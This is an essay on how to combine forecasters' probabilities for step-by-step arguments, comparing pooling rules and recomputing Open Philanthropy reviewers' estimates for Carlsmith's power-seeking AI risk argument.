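The theorem for the logarithmic pool starts from external Bayesianity, the requirement that pooling before updating give the same result as pooling after. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all the rules that meet this requirement and the conditions that lead to geometric averaging. As *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) states the result, a logarithmic pool whose weights sum to one is externally Bayesian. Conversely, any externally Bayesian rule must be such a pool if, apart from rescaling, the probability it gives an outcome depends only on that outcome and the forecasters' probabilities for it.

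The first half takes a line of algebra. New evidence multiplies each person's probability for an outcome by the same likelihood L, before rescaling. If the weights are w₁ to wₙ, the pool of the updated opinions is proportional to

(Lp₁)^w₁ × … × (Lpₙ)^wₙ = L × (p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ),

because L appears with exponents that sum to one. The right-hand side is the original pool, updated on the same evidence.

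Learning that the first step happened is evidence of this kind. After learning it, Ann gives the second step a probability of 90% and Ben gives it 10%. The logarithmic pool gives 50% whether they update before or after pooling, which is an instance of external Bayesianity for a single pair of end states. The linear pool gives 50% if they update before pooling and 82% if they pool before updating.

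Marginalisation and external Bayesianity conflict. The only pooling rules that satisfy marginalisation and respect unanimity are linear pools, and a linear pool that gives weight to more than one person fails external Bayesianity, as the example of Ann and Ben shows. Genest proved the conflict in 1984. It is less clear how much the conflict matters. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Dennis Lindley, and separately Genest and Zidek in their critical survey *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), objected to judging pooling rules by such tests at all. They argued that a pooled distribution is not one person's belief, so it need not behave like one. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) also suggests that people may have been too quick to dismiss the linear pool for failing these tests.

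Lindley's point has some force against external Bayesianity as a general ideal. It is weaker as a defence of pool-first, because pool-first ends by multiplying the pooled numbers using the chain rule, and a researcher who does that is already treating them as one person's probabilities.

### Shared independence

The linear pool can make two steps dependent even when Ann and Ben both consider them independent. Lehrer and Wagner (1983) discussed this problem in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue*, a reply to an earlier critic. For two events with four joint outcomes, a linear pool preserves independence in every case only if it gives one person all the weight. The logarithmic pool does preserve independence for two such events, so it gave 25% (50% × 50%) once the researcher asked about the second step on both branches.

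That success does not extend to larger problems. In *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis*, Genest and Wagner (1987) considered pooling rules in which the ratio of two outcomes' pooled probabilities does not depend on the forecasters' probabilities for other outcomes. They proved that, with five or more outcomes, the only such rule that preserves every independence the whole panel accepts is a dictatorship, which adopts one forecaster's probabilities. Carlsmith's six premises have seven end states, so any other rule of this kind will sometimes break an independence that every forecaster accepts.

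*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* gives an example in which losing independence costs an agent money. The agent knows that the tosses of a coin are independent and that its chance of heads is between 10% and 50%. Averaging the two extreme views gives two heads a probability of (1% + 25%) ÷ 2 = 13%, which is the multiply-first answer, and gives heads then tails a probability of 17%. An opponent sells the agent a $100 ticket on two heads for $13 and buys from the agent a $150 ticket on heads then tails for $25.50. Both prices are fair by the agent's averaged probabilities. If the true chance of heads is p, the opponent's expected profit is −250p² + 150p − 12.5 dollars. This is zero when p is 10% or 50% and positive in between, reaching a maximum of $10 at 30%.

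The example counts against multiply-first only if the truth may lie between the two forecasters' views. If one of the views is exactly right, the agent breaks even in expectation. The agent's odds are coherent and the opponent can lose on any particular pair of tosses, so this is not the usual guaranteed loss from incoherent odds.

### Pooling Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event has a table of probabilities conditional on the events that point to it. A step decomposition is a simple Bayesian network, so results about pooling networks apply to it. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, David Pennock and Michael Wellman prove that no rule can pool each table separately, as pool-first does, while also respecting unanimity, avoiding dictatorship and depending only on the members' complete probability distributions.

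In one example, the first agent gives event A a probability of 20% and event B, given A, 40%, while the second gives 80% for both. Averaging the agents' probabilities at each step gives 50% × 60% = 30% for A and B together. If the order is reversed so that B comes first, with both agents' beliefs unchanged, the averages become 63% for B and about 53% for A given B, and their product is 33.3%. Averaging each agent's own probability for A and B together gives 36% in either order.

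The proof generalises this reversal. The first event in the order is pooled on its unconditional probability, and the last on its probability given all the others. If the result must not depend on the order, the rule has to work for both, which amounts to requiring both marginalisation and external Bayesianity. A defender of pool-first could reply that the steps in a risk argument have a natural order, so nobody will reverse them. This avoids the example, but the defender then concedes that the result depends on how someone laid out the argument as well as on what the forecasters believe.

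Pennock and Wellman give a procedure for the logarithmic pool that works backwards. It pools the last table by the geometric mean of odds, then corrects each earlier table for the later ones. The factor of 0.6 on Ann's and Ben's first step is one such correction. *Graphical Models for Groups*, a later paper by Pennock and Wellman, adds that no rule can preserve all the independences that a Bayesian network can represent.

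### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

The theorems do not establish which rule forecasts best. Jaime Sevilla, who writes on forecasting methods, argued in September 2021 that the geometric mean of odds should be the default. He relied mainly on a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, in which about 1,300 forecasters answered 69 geopolitical questions and the geometric mean of odds scored better than the arithmetic mean and the median. He also cited external Bayesianity but considered it the weaker argument. *Aggregating forecasts* makes the same two arguments.

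His third argument concerned extreme answers. An outsider gives an event 10%, and an insider with private information gives it 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it barely changes if the insider says 1 in 10,000, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar point with a lottery. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, so the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain.

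The post itself gives a counterargument, that an extreme probability need not come from better information. For example, two experts might forecast the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, roughly one in a million, and the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. Only the second expert claims to know something about the outcome, yet that expert's probability is less extreme.

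Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, objected that the right average depends on what someone will use it for. Suppose a safe option is worth 10, a gamble pays 500 with some probability, and two experts put that probability at 10% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25 and better than the safe option. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes the gamble worth about 5 and worse than the safe option. If the second expert's estimate drops to one in a billion, the gamble is still worse under the geometric rule even with a prize a thousand times larger. Ord thought this plainly wrong when the other expert still says 10%.

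But Ord's second example does not favour the arithmetic mean of the probabilities either. Two experts put an institution's yearly chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, so they expect it to last 10 years and 1,000 years respectively. Averaging the lifetimes gives 505 years, equivalent to a yearly chance of about 0.2%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities implies a lifetime of only about 20 years. In both examples, Ord works out what each expert's view implies, then averages the results. For a step decomposition, the result of interest is the probability of the final outcome, so the same approach is to multiply each forecaster's step probabilities and then take the arithmetic mean of the products. This gives 41% for Ann and Ben.

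He also described a case in which every average gives the wrong answer. Three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately gives the third a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, so the third player's chance is 100%. Any average of the two answers is 50%, because averaging doesn't combine what the two players know about the cards.

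Sevilla partly agreed. He accepted the arithmetic mean when forecasters reason from mutually exclusive sets of assumptions, one of which is correct. He still favored the geometric mean of odds, though with less confidence than before, for forecasters who have already taken everything into account. A panel on AI risk may include both kinds of forecaster.

The scores that favour the geometric mean of odds also come from single questions that later resolved, so they do not test what happens when someone multiplies the answers. Sevilla estimated that the two means usually differ by no more than three percentage points when the individual probabilities are between 10% and 90%. Ann's and Ben's step answers are in that range, and both rules pool them to 50%. But their products are 81% and 1%, and the two rules give results 24 points apart when pooling those.

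## The incoherence of averaging across worldviews

A panel can publish the average of its members' probabilities for each step and the average of their probabilities for all the steps together. For Ann and Ben, these averages are 50% for the first step, 50% for the second given the first, and 41% for both. All three averages are correct, but someone who bets at all three can lose money however things turn out.

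### A sure loss for Ann and Ben

A probability can serve as a price. If someone thinks an event is 41% likely, their fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens is $0.41, and they should be willing to buy or sell at that price. A conditional probability is the price of a ticket that is refunded if the condition fails. Prices are coherent if no combination of trades at those prices guarantees a loss. Philosophers call such a combination a Dutch book.

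Suppose the panel trades tickets at prices set by its published averages. A bookmaker sells the panel a ticket on both steps happening, and buys from it a ticket on step two given step one and half a ticket on step one. The table shows the bookmaker's gain on each trade, in dollars.

| Bookmaker's trade | Step 1 fails | Step 1 happens, step 2 fails | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells "both" for 0.41 | +0.41 | +0.41 | −0.59 |
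| Buys "step 2 given step 1" for 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Buys half of "step 1" for 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Total | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

The bookmaker's 16-cent profit is the panel covariance. The second and third trades together cost $0.25 and pay exactly what a ticket on both steps would pay, and the panel buys that ticket for $0.41. With other numbers, the bookmaker buys mean(q) tickets on step one instead of half a ticket, and the profit in every outcome is mean(pq) − mean(p) × mean(q). If the covariance is negative, reversing all three trades guarantees a profit of the same size. In the train journey example, the profit is 6 cents.

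Neither forecaster has this problem alone. Ann's prices are $0.90, $0.90 and $0.81. Because 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, the bookmaker would only break even against her, and the same is true of Ben.

The trades don't have to happen at the same time either. Suppose the panel prices step two only after step one happens, again by averaging its members' answers with equal weights. The bookmaker knows in advance that this price will be $0.50, so he makes the other two trades now and, if step one happens, uses the half ticket's $0.50 payout to buy the ticket on step two. The profit is still $0.16.

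The panel could avoid the sure loss by cutting the 41% to 25%, as pool-first does, or by raising the second step to the reweighted 82%. Either change makes the prices coherent, so the sure loss doesn't establish which number to change, and an objection to pool-first on its own needs a different argument.

### When everyone agrees on the conclusion

Suppose Carla thinks there is a 90% chance that some company will deploy a dangerous AI system, but only a 10% chance that people would then lose control of it. Dan reverses the two probabilities. Both conclude that the risk is 9%.

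| End state | Carla | Dan | Pool-first | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Deployment, control kept | 81% | 1% | 25% | 41% |
| Deployment, control lost | 9% | 9% | 25% | 9% |

Pooling the forecasters' probabilities for each step before multiplying gives a risk of 25%, almost three times the 9% that each forecaster believes. No weighting of their overall estimates could produce 25%, because any weighted average of 9% and 9% is 9%.

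Ann and Ben reach very different conclusions, but both put the chance that step one happens and step two fails at 9%, while pool-first gives 25%. If the panel keeps its averaged steps but answers 9% to that one question, as both members do, the bookmaker can again take 16 cents from it.

Averaging each step across forecasters with the arithmetic mean and then multiplying can give a higher probability than any forecaster's own product, but never one below the lowest of those products. An arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean of the same numbers. The geometric means of the steps multiply to the geometric mean of the forecasters' products, which cannot be below the smallest product. Pooling the steps first will therefore overstate the risk when forecasters agree that some step will fail but disagree about which.

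### The discursive dilemma

A well-known version of this problem arises in groups that vote yes or no. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each will support the sacrifice only if they think the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
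|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Under a premise-based procedure, the employees vote on each of the three questions and the majority answers determine the decision, so they give up the pay rise although all three oppose doing so. Under a conclusion-based procedure, they vote on the decision itself and keep the rise. Pool-first resembles the premise-based procedure, and multiply-first resembles the conclusion-based one. If each "yes" becomes 90% and each "no" 10%, each employee's three probabilities multiply to 8.1%, but the averaged probabilities multiply to 25.4%.

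Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts, where a finding of liability can depend on whether judges vote on the separate legal questions or on the verdict. They saw it as a hard choice between two procedures. List and Pettit draw a more general lesson, that a group taking a majority vote on every question can reach judgments that contradict each other. Mongin (2012) insists on keeping these two problems apart. Here, having to choose between 25% and 41% is like the court's problem, while publishing the 41% beside two steps at 50% is the contradiction that List and Pettit describe.

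They prove that no voting procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts every combination of rational individual views, treats all members and all propositions alike, and gives an answer on every proposition. They leave degrees of confidence aside as a separate task, and the theorem does not carry over to them. Averaging the forecasters' probabilities for every end state treats all forecasters and all events alike, and the result is always coherent. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, note a similar contrast. Deciding each premise separately leads to dictatorship when the judgments are yes or no, but when they are probabilities, analogous conditions lead only to weighted averages. A panel of forecasters can therefore escape the dilemma more easily than a court can, because it only has to stop taking simple averages of conditional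 probabilities.

List and Pettit report that majority judgments never contradict each other if the group is odd-sized and its members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every proposition. This is the yes-or-no counterpart of the earlier result about medians, and it has the same limit, because a consistent ranking of forecasters does not close the gap under the arithmetic mean.

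### Spurious unanimity

A defender of pool-first can answer that an agreement like Carla's and Dan's deserves no special respect. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin made the general argument in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in goods and people that will end a way of life it considers backward. The other group treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin thinks an international organisation should not use this agreement to justify funding the bridge. He calls the agreement spurious unanimity because the two groups want the same thing for conflicting reasons.

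Mongin's argument is about preferences, but others have extended it to beliefs. Dietrich and List cite him when they suggest that a pooling rule should have to preserve consensus only on the premises, since people may agree about a derived event without agreeing on any basis for it. Mongin (2008) attributes the impossibility of combining yes-or-no judgments to the requirement to respect unanimity. On this view, the panel does not have to adopt 9% just because Carla and Dan both arrive at it.

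It doesn't follow that the panel should say 25%. Mongin states that spurious unanimity gives an observer no reason to take the opposite side either. The bridge case also differs from Carla and Dan's. If the people in the poor country found out which group had predicted the effects correctly, they would no longer agree, because either the second group would turn against the bridge or the first would lose its main reason for wanting it. By contrast, the risk would be 9% whether Carla's whole view or Dan's turned out to be right.

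The risk differs from 9% only if Carla and Dan are each right about one step. If Carla is right about deployment and Dan about control, the risk is 81%, and the other way round it is 1%. Pool-first gives these two hybrids as much weight as the views Carla and Dan actually hold. That might be reasonable if deployment and control are unrelated subjects, but it is much harder to defend if each forecaster's two answers come from a single opinion about the world.

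Mongin's second example directly challenges unanimity about probabilities. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, look at it and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Someone who drew white will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew white too. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white and that the probability is 100%.

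The urn example, like the earlier one with the three card players, depends on private information. If the two people hear each other's answers, each realises that the other drew white, and both change their minds. But Carla and Dan may have read the same reports and discussed them, and still disagree because they interpret the evidence differently. In that case, the urn example gives no reason to override the 9%. It also doesn't support pool-first, which does not involve inferring what anyone has seen.

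### One belief behind several steps

A worldview is a set of background beliefs that shapes a person's answers to several steps at once. One such belief in arguments about AI risk is how well institutions respond to warnings. Someone who thinks they respond well will expect companies to hold back systems that fail safety tests, regulators to step in after the first accidents, and governments to cooperate if an accident starts to spread. People who hold this view can point out that forecasters often mistake warnings for predictions. A warning that something will happen unless people act gives little information about what will happen if they do. Someone with the opposite view expects commercial pressure to override safety concerns at every stage.

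The following table gives invented numbers for the two views.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Institutions respond well | Institutions respond badly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company deploys a dangerous system despite warnings | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| The system causes a major disaster | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Nobody contains it | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| All three | 0.2% | 33.6% | 7% |

The last figure in the bottom row is the product of the three averages. The average of the two views' own products is 16.9%.

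The 7% would be correct if a coin toss before each step decided whether institutions respond well or badly. Neither forecaster believes this. They disagree about what institutions are like, but both expect the institutions that fail to stop deployment to be much the same ones that later have to contain the disaster. If institutions have already ignored the warnings and then let a disaster happen, they probably respond badly in general, so the third step should be far more likely than 35%. If the panel trusts the two views equally at the start, the probability of that step should be 58%.

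A single forecaster can make the same mistake. Suppose Elena is undecided between the two views and gives each a 50% chance. If she answers every step by averaging the two views' probabilities, she will also arrive at 7%. To answer the later questions correctly, she has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and consider what she could infer from that about institutions. Carlsmith's concern that people may not fully take the earlier premises into account is especially relevant here, because the premise has to change her opinion about something the question doesn't mention.

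This makes it hard to estimate probabilities for Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises. The fourth assumes that it is difficult to build systems that don't seek power, which is compatible with many different worlds. In some, early accidents have already led to a strong response. In others, well-behaved AI systems are helping to defend against dangerous ones, or a dangerous system appears too quickly for anyone to react. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of large-scale damage in each of these worlds, then weight it by how likely that world is given the earlier premises.

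### Keeping each worldview whole

A researcher can instead use a mixture, calculating the probability of catastrophe within each worldview and then taking a weighted average of the results. When each forecaster represents one worldview and all the weights are equal, this is the same as multiply-first. But a mixture can also combine arguments that have no steps in common.

In Carlsmith's argument, several things must all happen for there to be a catastrophe, so humanity survives if any one of them fails to happen. Some writers describe survival as "disjunctive" on this view. Others, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, see survival as "conjunctive". On their view, many groups are racing to build advanced AI, any of them could cause a catastrophe, and several things must all go right to prevent one. The two arguments have different steps, so a researcher could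 not average them step by step even if that were a good idea.

A published interactive model based on Carlsmith's premises partly implements such a mixture. It calculates one probability from the six premises and another from broader considerations, such as the accuracy of past predictions of catastrophe, and users choose how to weight them. Its creators thought people should also be uncertain whether survival is conjunctive or disjunctive. They proposed a second model, in which success needs several things to go right, to run alongside the first, but the published version contains only Carlsmith's chain. People who later discussed the model at a workshop agreed that the two views needed balancing.

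To balance the two views, a researcher could use Carlsmith's original 5% for the first. For the second, suppose that survival needs four safeguards to hold and that each has a 70% chance of holding if the earlier ones have. Survival is then 24% likely and catastrophe 76%. Giving the second view a weight of one-fifth produces an estimate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 76%, or about 19%. The second view contributes about 15 of those 19 percentage points, so the estimate depends far more on its weight than on any small change to Carlsmith's premises. There may be little evidence for choosing that weight, but readers can see the choice and try a different one.

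Pool-first also gives a lower risk than multiply-first in one layout and a higher risk in the other. For a panel split like Ann and Ben, six steps leading to catastrophe gave a risk of 1.6% under pool-first and 26.6% under multiply-first. If the chain instead has six safeguards that must all hold, those percentages are the probabilities of survival, so the risk is 98.4% under pool-first and 73.4% under multiply-first. With a panel like this, pool-first therefore understates the probability of whichever outcome the researcher has placed at the end of the chain.

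### Numbers that nobody believes

Lindley objected, as did Genest and Zidek, that a pooled distribution is not anyone's belief and need not behave like one. This is right if the numbers only describe the panel. Suppose one square room measures 9 metres by 9 and another measures 1 metre by 1. Their average length and width are both 5 metres, and their average area is 41 square metres. These averages don't contradict each other, even though 5 × 5 is 25. In the same way, a table that gives averages of 50%, 50% and 41% for Ann and Ben accurately describes their answers.

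The inconsistency matters when someone uses the table to make a decision. A builder who orders 25 square metres of carpet for each of the surveyor's rooms will run out. Likewise, suppose a government wants $100 million to be available if both steps happen. If the probability of both is 41%, a contract that pays this sum is worth $41 million. But if each step has a 50% probability, the government could get the same cover for $25 million. It would buy $50 million of cover against step one and agree now to spend that payout, if it comes, on $100 million of cover against step two. The table therefore implies two prices for the same protection. A government that trusts it can't tell which is right, and could waste $16 million even if no bookmaker exploits the inconsistency.

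The reply is also hard to reconcile with one of the main arguments for working step by step. Dietrich and List suggest that a premise-based approach suits a "rational collective agent", a group that forms its beliefs by reasoning from premises to conclusions as a person would. If the panel is such an agent, its prices should not guarantee a loss.

The reply is stronger against the complaint about Carla and Dan. A panel that publishes two steps at 50% and a conclusion of 25% is coherent, so no bookmaker can exploit its numbers. Its conclusion differs from what both members think, but a panel can disagree with its members and still be coherent. There may be good reason to believe that Carla is the better judge of deployment and Dan of control, in which case the risk is well above 9%.

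That person would be using the panel's answers as evidence for their own belief, which is close to what Lindley recommended. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* explains that he proposed naming one person, real or imaginary, who starts with their own probabilities and updates them on hearing the experts' opinions. This person, called a supra-Bayesian, may end up at 25%, 41% or some other number for Ann and Ben, depending on what they think the two forecasters know. Because the result is one person's belief, the step probabilities have to multiply to the probability of the conclusion.

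## Twelve reviewers of one report, recomputed

Open Philanthropy asked a varied group to review Carlsmith's report and give probabilities for his six premises. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the twelve reviews whose writers agreed to publication, two of them anonymous, and links to a spreadsheet of the numbers. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023.

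The spreadsheet has one row for each reviewer and no average, median or other pooled figure. The products and pooled figures below are new calculations from the published answers, and nobody on the panel has endorsed them.

### The reviewers and their answers

In the LessWrong discussion of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, someone asked why so few of the reviewers were mainstream machine-learning researchers. The reply was that learning how they in particular would react had not been a priority. According to the same reply, Open Philanthropy approached a few reviewers because it expected them to have well-developed views that were more pessimistic or more optimistic than the report's. It also asked a few thoughtful people from other backgrounds, to see how they would react, and invited reviews from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

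The reviewers had read the report before answering, so they had seen Carlsmith's numbers. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, took three of his six answers from Carlsmith: 80% for incentives, 40% for the difficulty of alignment and 65% for high-impact failures. A LessWrong commenter who tried the same exercise admitted to being "hopelessly anchored" on the report.

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a probability for every step. The table shows each reviewer's six probabilities in percent, their product, and the overall estimate the reviewer gave separately.

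| Reviewer | 1. Feasible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 43.5 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 | 12 |
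| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2 |

Some reviewers drew the line between steps in different places from others. Aschenbrenner thought that if AI systems did take over, they would probably be only slightly misaligned, and he compared the most likely result to a disfavoured political party winning power. He gave 20% at step 5, where he mostly counted only catastrophic takeovers. He said he would have given a lower number at step 6 if he had also counted the milder ones.

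Suppose he had done so and answered 40% and 25% instead of 20% and 50%. His product would be the same, but the panel's average would rise by about two points on step 5 and fall by about three on step 6. The pool-first answer would barely change. Still, a step average may combine answers to slightly different questions, and that problem affects a reviewer's own product less.

### Four rules, two orders

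| Rule | All nine: pool-first | All nine: multiply-first | Without Thorstad: pool-first | Without Thorstad: multiply-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.6% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities, not rescaled | 1.2% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Multiplying each reviewer's step probabilities before pooling doubles the final estimate with the arithmetic mean, but cuts it by more than half with the median or the geometric mean of odds.

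Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both forecast AI progress, gave high answers to almost every question. Their products are the two highest and make up about 73% of the arithmetic mean, with the other seven reviewers making up the rest. Without these two, the multiply-first estimate falls to 3.9% and the pool-first estimate to 2.8%.

The median goes the other way because most reviewers with low products have them because of one or two low answers, which fall on different steps. Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, is far above the median on steps 1, 3 and 5, but puts only 10% on step 4 and has a product of 2.3%. Garfinkel's lowest answer is 15% on step 3, and Aschenbrenner's lowest are on steps 1 and 5. Taking the median of each step discards nearly all of these low answers, and the six medians (65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%) multiply to 9.6%, which is higher than six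 of the nine reviewers' own products. The median of the nine products is Christian Tarsney's 3.5%.

For the geometric mean of odds, the gap again comes from rescaling the raw 1.2%. Multiplying first rescales it once. Most reviewers think catastrophe unlikely, so the geometric means of the "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" probabilities add up to 0.89, and dividing by that changes little. Pooling first rescales at each of the six steps, where the reviewers disagree much more, and the six divisors multiply to 0.26.

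David Thorstad's answers show how differently the rules treat an extreme forecaster. He gave 0.1% for the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% for disempowerment, and his step probabilities multiply to about one in 4.5 million. One LessWrong commenter laughed at the figure. Another also found some of the numbers ridiculous, but pointed out that very low probabilities are not wrong in principle, since anyone who spreads belief over millions of possibilities must assign some.

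Raising Thorstad's product to one in a thousand would leave the arithmetic mean of the products at 11.2% but raise the geometric mean of odds from 1.3% to 3.4%. So a researcher who uses the geometric rule has to judge whether Thorstad means one in 4.5 million or just "almost certainly not". He also matters a good deal under pool-first with the arithmetic mean, because his 0.1% and 0.5% each count for a ninth of a step average. Removing him therefore raises that result from 5.6% to 7.8%.

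### Where the factor of two comes from

The next table compares the plain averages with the reweighted conditionals, in which each person's answer is weighted by the product of their earlier answers. It also gives the running product under each order.

| Step | Plain average | Reweighted conditional | Pool-first so far | Multiply-first so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 62% | 62% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
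| 2. Incentives | 67% | 64% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 52% | 62% | 21.7% | 24.4% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 58% | 66% | 12.5% | 16.2% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 53% | 74% | 6.7% | 11.9% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 84% | 94% | 5.6% | 11.2% |

After two steps, multiply-first gives a lower estimate than pool-first, because the panel covariance between those steps is slightly negative. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel doubted that the systems would be feasible by 2070 but thought the incentives would be strong if they were. Thorstad and Anonymous 1 held the opposite views. Someone who saw only the first two columns of answers would have expected pool-first to overstate the risk.

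Step 5 does the most to reverse this. The plain average there is 53%, but only three of the nine reviewers answered between 40% and 65%, and answers ranged from 0.5% to 95%. By that step, Kokotajlo and Lifland together have 59% of the weight, and Thorstad has almost none because he thought the world was so unlikely to get that far. Reweighting doesn't simply favour high answers, since Anonymous 1 said 90% on step 5 but gets less than 3% of the weight because they gave step 4 only a 10% chance.

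The reviewers' comments suggest a possible reason why their answers on different steps are correlated. Several of them discuss warning shots, meaning early AI accidents that alarm people without being catastrophic. Kokotajlo thought that much of other people's optimism came from expecting such warnings, and that there were many ways suitable ones could fail to occur. Anonymous 1 was optimistic that warning shots would prevent high-impact failures. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, wanted Carlsmith to treat warning shots as a separate variable.

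The reviewers also disagreed about how well society responds to danger. Aschenbrenner expected it to be very cautious, and cited the suspension of a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects. Nate Soares, another of the twelve, drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he called it a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot and predicted that governments would not even ban the riskiest research on viruses in response. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but also mentioned the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

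A belief of this kind affects the answers to steps 4 and 5 together, and perhaps step 3 as well. This supports interpreting at least some of the covariance as a difference in worldview, but it doesn't rule out that some people just write down higher numbers.

### A panel chosen for disagreement

Open Philanthropy's recruiting method suits its purpose, which was to hear good objections, but it makes the results a poor guide to what any larger group thinks. The nine are not a representative sample of machine-learning researchers, philosophers or forecasters, so the mean of 11.2% does not estimate any profession's opinion.

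The size of the gap also depends partly on how the reviewers were recruited. Deliberately inviting both pessimists and optimists produces a wide spread of opinion, probably on several steps at once, and so a wide gap. Anchoring on Carlsmith's numbers narrows the gap by pulling answers together. We can't tell from these data which influence is stronger.

The direction of the difference is a bit more robust than the figures themselves. If any single reviewer is removed, the arithmetic mean is still higher under multiply-first, by a factor of at least 1.6. But with so few reviewers, including or excluding one person changes the figures considerably. Without Kokotajlo, the mean of the products is 7.1% and the pool-first result is 4.0%. Without Thorstad, they are 12.6% and 7.8%.

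The panel also can't show which order is more accurate, because none of the outcomes has resolved and the calculation assumes equal weights. Open Philanthropy had no evidence about whether Kokotajlo and Thorstad were equally good forecasters.

### Direct estimates and products

For eight of the nine reviewers, the direct estimate equals the product of the step probabilities, apart from rounding. The two match because of how the question was worded. On his form, Aschenbrenner was asked for the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true", which is the same event as the product. He answered by listing where he differed from Carlsmith and calculating the result, which was about 0.5% with his own view of when the systems would become feasible, or about 1.3% with Carlsmith's. The match between the two columns is therefore not independent evidence that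 the products are sound.

Kokotajlo is the exception. His step probabilities multiply to 43.5%, but his direct estimate is 65%. In the LessWrong discussion, he attributed the difference partly to the multiple-stage fallacy, the idea that splitting an argument into many steps lowers the final estimate. In his review, he also argued for giving some minimal deference to people more pessimistic than himself.

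The two numbers can't both be right if they refer to the same event. If Kokotajlo keeps his 77% for step 1, the other five steps must multiply to about 84% to reach 65%, or roughly 97% each. His answers for those steps were 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%, which multiply to about 57%. Either some of those answers are too low in his own judgment or the 65% is too high, and he evidently trusted the 65% more. Using the 65% in place of his product raises the multiply-first mean from 11.2% to 13.6%, and his estimate then accounts for more than half of that mean.

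Ben Garfinkel, at the other end of the scale, was also surprised by his estimate. In the LessWrong discussion, he wrote that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent than the 0.4% his answers implied. He was open to the idea that having so many steps had biased him downwards, even if the argument does need all of them. Carlsmith said he was open to it too. The commenter who admitted to anchoring had expected something like 65% to 85%, but got about 50% even after merging the last three steps into one.

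In all three cases the product is the lower number. That fits the complaint about too many steps, though people whose product matches their intuition have little reason to write in. The effect of the correction also varies widely with the pooling rule. Changing Garfinkel's 0.4% to 2% multiplies his estimate by five, but adds only 0.2 percentage points to the mean of the products and leaves the median unchanged. The geometric mean of odds rises from 1.3% to 1.6%.

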